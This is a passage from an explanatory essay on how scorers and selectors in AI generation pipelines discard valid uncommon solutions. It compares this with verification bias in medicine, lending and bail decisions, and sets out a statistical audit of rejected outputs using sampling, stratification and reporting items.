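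If AlphaGo had used the same networks but dropped every move with a probability below 1%, it could never have played move 37. But when time is short, delaying the search of a move can have the same effect as pruning it. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen by a human. AlphaGo responded badly and lost the game.

FunSearch also favoured a rare kind of solution. On a smaller version of the vector problem, fewer than 1% of full-sized sets have a certain symmetry, yet all three successful runs found symmetric ones. FunSearch looks for programs that build sets, and a simpler program can probably build a symmetric set. A solution that is rare among correct answers can therefore be easy for a particular search to find.

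### What a grid leaves unprotected

A grid protects only the differences its designer chose. If the grid in the sorting example recorded only program length, B would compete with A in the same cell and lose, 45 to 50. On the fraction problem, a grid with one cell for each final answer would keep only one correct solution, probably one that uses x. *RankEvolve* (2026) sorts programs by their length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population, so two programs with different algorithms can still compete for one cell.

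Similarly, a grid that sorts stories from romance to horror won't necessarily keep both first-person and third-person ones. When *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* instead varied whether a spy or a politician was the hero, many stories neglected how the two characters interacted.

The dimensions don't always need to be precise. Lehman and Stanley divided their hard maze into square grids of different sizes and treated robots as identical if they finished in the same square. Novelty search worked about as well as before on all but the two coarsest grids, which had 4 and 16 squares.

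Within a cell, the scorer still determines which candidate survives. If it underrates every k solution by the same amount, the ranking within a cell reserved for the k route doesn't change. But if it rates a k solution with an arithmetic mistake above a correct one, the cell keeps the wrong solution. If the user wants only one answer, the scorer must also compare the survivors from different cells, and the k solution can lose at that stage.

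Evaluators that run programs can check some requirements exactly, but people still have to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Keeping more kinds of program in the search wouldn't correct a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

Maintaining variety also takes more computation. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) acknowledges that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. A grid with ten ranges per dimension has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10,000 in four. FunSearch had to generate about two million programs to find the full-sized set of vectors, at an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that starting from near-duplicates wastes much of this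 kind of budget. Such expense may be reasonable for a new mathematical result, but not for an ordinary chatbot reply.

### Do judges undervalue original work?

There is good evidence that human experts give lower scores to highly novel research proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, with proposals assigned to expert evaluators at random. Some of the novel proposals may have deserved their lower scores, since untested ideas can be more likely to fail, so the result doesn't prove that the evaluators were wrong.

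The evidence about automatic judges is less direct. Preference models can learn raters' bias toward typical text. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the AI judge's quality ratings mostly agreed with people's, but the correlation dropped among the texts it rated highest, which a strong selector would keep. The suspected cause was wording that earned high ratings without being good. Texts with such wording would displace better ones, whether or not the better ones were original.

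A judge trained to imitate human decisions can learn any bias in those decisions. The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* rewards an agent for predicting which papers conferences accepted, not for judging them well. If reviewers had tended to reject original papers, an agent would score higher by learning to reject them too.

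## How to measure what a selector removes

Users of a selector normally see only what it keeps. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to each of 100 problems, and a selector keeps the 1,000 it rates highest. People check those 1,000 and find that 800 are valid, but nobody checks the other 9,000. Without labels on the rejects, any number of them could be valid, so the selector's recall (the share of valid candidates that it keeps) could be anything from 8% to 100%.

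### The same problem in medicine, lending and the courts

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine screening 500 people for cancer with a scan. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

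Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Adjusting for the people who weren't biopsied gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan detected only 57%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54%.

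Lenders learn whether an applicant would repay only if they grant the loan. Reject inference means estimating what refused applicants would have done. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had unusually good data for this because a lender called Monedo had approved 1,967 applications from customers in Spain at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those approved in the normal way. The scoring clearly helped, but if Monedo normally accepted 30% of applicants, the middle of its historical range, these rates imply that about 22% of those it refused would have repaid.

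Few lenders have such data, so most ignore refused applicants or guess their outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues found that treating every refused applicant as a bad risk produced the worst of ten scoring models. In their simulation, a test using only accepted applicants estimated that about 1% of a model's loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Estimating the missing outcomes from existing scores roughly halved the error. This method is less suitable for finding unusual correct outputs that a selector has removed, because if a scorer rates a valid solution at 0.02, an estimate based on that score will count it as almost certainly wrong.

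*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would fail to return. Its method uses differences between judges, since lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would hold. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the visible and hidden errors often harm different people. For example, a bad loan costs the lender money, but repayment data don't show the harm to an applicant who was wrongly refused. Similarly, users may complain about wrong answers they receive but not about correct answers they never saw.

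### The steps of an audit

AI developers have an advantage over lenders and judges, because they can store a rejected candidate and check it later without releasing it to anyone. An audit has six steps:

1. Log every candidate with its score, its problem and the point at which the selector dropped it. Record separately any case in which the scorer crashed or gave no verdict.
2. Draw a random sample of the rejects and have people label each one valid or invalid without seeing its score.
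3. If a search dropped unfinished solutions, have the generator complete each sampled one several times, as Yu and colleagues did.
4. Sort the valid outputs by approach, including both kept and rejected ones. Decide which approaches are common from the whole pool, because the survivors may already lack some of them.
5. Compare how often common and uncommon valid outputs survive.
6. Repeat the comparison with stricter and looser selection.

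In the example with 10,000 candidates, suppose the auditor labels 300 of the 9,000 rejects and finds 9 valid ones. That is 3%, which implies about 270 lost valid outputs and a recall of 800/1,070, or 75%. For a share p found among n labels, Wilson's method gives the 95% interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval runs from 1.6% to 5.6% of the rejects, or roughly 145 to 505 lost outputs, so recall could be between 61% and 85%. This interval covers only these 10,000 candidates. To predict the selector's behaviour on new problems, the auditor would also need to account for differences between problems, for example by repeatedly resampling whole problems.

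When a selector rejects many actions, even a small error rate among the rejects can amount to a large loss. Lawyers face the same problem when they search large document collections and leave part of them unread. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an early practice of sampling 2,399 documents to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that people present such samples as if they estimated recall equally precisely. In the worked example, an elusion of 3%, give or take 2 points, would mean a recall anywhere from 64% to 90%.

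### Survival of common and uncommon approaches

Suppose that labelling every candidate would have given these results:

| Valid outputs | Kept | Rejected | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common approaches | 780 | 120 | 87% |
| Uncommon approaches | 20 | 150 | 12% |
| All | 800 | 270 | 75% |

Common approaches supply most of the valid outputs, so the overall recall of 75% is close to the recall for those approaches. It does not show that the selector removes seven of every eight valid outputs from uncommon approaches.

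A random sample of 300 rejects would contain, on average, four valid outputs with common approaches and five with uncommon ones. An auditor who found exactly those numbers could be fairly confident that the two groups' survival rates differed, but couldn't say by how much. From five uncommon outputs in the sample, the auditor could estimate only that the selector had rejected between about 65 and 345 valid uncommon outputs in total, so their survival rate could be anywhere from 5% to 24%. For common approaches, the range is 72% to 94%.

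Bad luck could also hide most of the gap. About 4% of such samples would contain no more than one uncommon valid output. An auditor who found one would estimate that 30 had been lost and that 40% survived, while an auditor who found none would estimate that 100% survived. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cancers. A single missed cancer would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had biopsies, and found that the corrected estimates of test accuracy were about as precise as those from 100 fully checked people.

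The sample is even less informative about individual approaches. If the 170 uncommon outputs were divided equally among ten approaches that the selector treated alike, a sample of 300 labels would include no valid reject from a given approach about 60% of the time.

Mistakes in sorting the outputs can matter more than the sample size. Suppose the auditor labelled all 10,000 candidates but put 10% of each group into the other. Because common outputs are much more numerous, 78 kept ones would join the uncommon group, and its apparent survival rate would rise from 12% to 40%. The auditor should therefore have people recheck the uncommon group in particular, including its kept outputs.

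The gap might also come from differences in the problems instead of the approaches. Suppose the selector keeps 90% of valid outputs for easy problems and 10% for hard ones, whatever the approach. If 96% of common outputs are for easy problems and 98% of uncommon ones are for hard problems, the survival rates would again be about 87% and 12%. Comparing only outputs for the same problem rules out this explanation.

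Once the auditor has scores and labels, testing other cutoffs takes little extra work. If keeping 2,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raised the survival of uncommon outputs from 12% to 60%, many of them must have scored just below the original cutoff, and a looser one would recover them. If survival rose only to 15%, most of them must rank far lower. Beam search requires new runs for this test, because a wider beam also changes which candidates the generator writes next.

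### Labelling more of the likely losses

Labelling more rejects at random is inefficient when 97% of them are invalid. Stratified sampling divides the rejects into groups and samples each one separately, so the auditor can label more from the groups that probably contain uncommon valid outputs.

Suppose a program that takes little compute flags 1,000 of the 9,000 rejects because their text suggests an uncommon approach, and the flagged rejects include 135 of the 150 uncommon valid ones. The auditor labels 150 flagged rejects and 150 unflagged ones. The flagged sample would typically contain 20 uncommon and 2 common valid outputs, while the unflagged sample would contain 2 common ones and no uncommon ones.

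Pooling the samples would give 24 valid outputs in 300, or 8%, which wrongly implies that 720 of the 9,000 rejects were valid. Reweighting corrects this by counting each label according to how many rejects it represents. A flagged label represents 1,000/150, or about 6.7 rejects, and an unflagged one represents 8,000/150, or about 53. The reweighted estimate is 133 uncommon and 120 common valid outputs lost, close to the true 150 and 120.

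With this design, the standard error of the uncommon count is about 40% smaller than with 300 random labels. A simple random sample would need more than 800 labels to do as well. But if the flags were no better than chance, the same design would increase the standard error by over a quarter. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) similarly found that stratification cut the variance of accuracy estimates by more than 65% in some cases, and warns that badly chosen strata can raise it.

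*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. This is a safe choice for estimating a model's overall performance, but here it would give the flagged rejects only 33 of the 300 labels and reduce the standard error for uncommon outputs by about 5%. An auditor looking for a small group has to accept a riskier allocation.

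The unflagged rejects still need a reasonably large sample. If a sample of 150 contains no uncommon valid outputs, there could still be up to about 160 among all 8,000, so the program may have missed more than it found.

Auditors can also stratify by score, as in *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes sorting images into score bands and sampling from each. The researchers chose not to reweight their labels, because they wanted a small test set with a balance of positive and negative images and many hard cases. An unweighted sample like this helps find a classifier's weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how many valid outputs a selector removed. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours importance sampling, which can give each candidate a different chance of being labelled and weights the results accordingly.

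### Other ways to check rejected outputs

| Method | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Random acceptance | Bad outputs reach users | Rare groups, unless the system accepts many rejects |
| Constructed equivalents | Writing rules for the rewrites | Differences that the rules can't produce |
| Rollouts | Extra generation | Valid paths that the generator seldom completes |
| Second scorer | Another check of every reject | Errors that both scorers make |
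| Expert review | Experts' time | Cases that the definition of "valid" handles badly |

Random acceptance means letting some rejects through and observing what happens. Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad ones than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. In the worked example, releasing 90 random rejects would expose users to about 87 invalid outputs. Random acceptance is rarely sensible for mathematics, where people can check rejects without releasing them. It is more useful when an output's value depends on what happens next, as with a clarifying question.

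An auditor can cheaply test thousands of constructed equivalents, such as Xin's rewritten answers, because the tests run on ordinary processors. However, they cover only the changes that someone thought to write rules for. Adding a full stop to "14" is easy to automate, but no simple rule turns an x solution into a k solution.

Rollouts tend to understate the loss of unusual paths. Suppose the 150 uncommon rejects were unfinished solutions, each of which the generator completes correctly 5% of the time. If the auditor sampled 16 completions of each, 44% of these solutions would have no correct completion, so the auditor would count 84 losses instead of 150 and put survival at 19% instead of 12%. Sampling several hundred more completions for each of a few dozen paths that had no correct completion would show how large this error is.

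A second scorer can check all 9,000 rejects, but its verdicts need checking too. If it wrongly accepts just 2% of the 8,730 invalid rejects, it produces about 175 false discoveries, which is more than the number of uncommon valid outputs the selector lost. It may also repeat the first scorer's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. It is therefore safer to use a second scorer to choose strata for human labelling than to treat its verdicts as final labels.

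Experts can recognise a valid approach that no program was designed to accept, but they can check only a small sample. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 177 model-written counterexamples to mathematical claims, including 76 that the automatic verifiers had rejected, and confirmed 74 of the rejections. This suggests that mistaken rejections are uncommon, but with only 76 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

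Experts' labels also depend on how they define a valid output. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reviewed 2,821 programs that had passed a basic set of tests and failed a stricter one. Under the first written definition, 68.84% of the programs were truly wrong, but after three revisions the figure fell to 47.57%. The other failures were due to problems such as invalid test inputs, time limits, or extra tests that rejected correct code, so an auditor who trusted the stricter tests would have mislabelled many programs.

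None of these methods can find an approach that the generator never wrote. If none of the 10,000 candidates uses a third route, the audit has no survival rate for it. The developer can also test the scorer on solutions written by people, other models or an earlier version of the generator. Earlier versions are especially useful after reinforcement learning, because the current model may have stopped producing the kinds of solutions that the scorer used to reject.

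### What a report on a selector should state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for verifiers used in training, and much of it also applies to selectors. A report that lets readers judge what a selector removes should include:

- The scorer's name, version and settings. Xin found that two settings of the same answer checker disagreed on 49.9% of correct rewrites.
- The numbers of candidates generated, kept, rejected and left without a verdict. *KernelAudit* (2026), which tests checkers of AI-written programs for graphics processors, reports that the six checkers rejected between 9 and 21 of 172 correct programs. For records that nobody could resolve, it gives results with all of them counted as correct and then with all of them counted as wrong.
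- Coverage beside accuracy, both before and after selection. If 95 of the 100 problems had a valid candidate in the pool and only 85 had one among the survivors, the selector lost every valid answer to ten problems, which the 80% figure for survivors wouldn't show.
- False-negative and false-positive rates with intervals, measured on the generator's own outputs. If the scores also train the generator, the report should give these rates for the start and end of training.
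- Error rates by approach, answer format and difficulty. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. It accepted none when the reference answer was below 10,000, and all of them when it was 10,000 or more.
- The largest loss in any group, even if the overall rate is low. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares validators while limiting each to rejecting 5% of valid solutions, which makes the comparison fair. But in the worked example, a selector could stay within that limit and still remove 31% of the uncommon valid outputs.
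- How the false rejections are spread across tasks, since most may come from verifiers that reject everything, as in *VerifierBench*.
- Survival by approach at several selection strengths, with the number of labelled outputs behind each rate. Variety among correct outputs, which Karouzos and colleagues measured, is a useful addition, but it doesn't identify the approaches that disappeared.
- The definition of a valid output, the number of completions per unfinished path, and how often two people agreed when they sorted the same outputs by approach.
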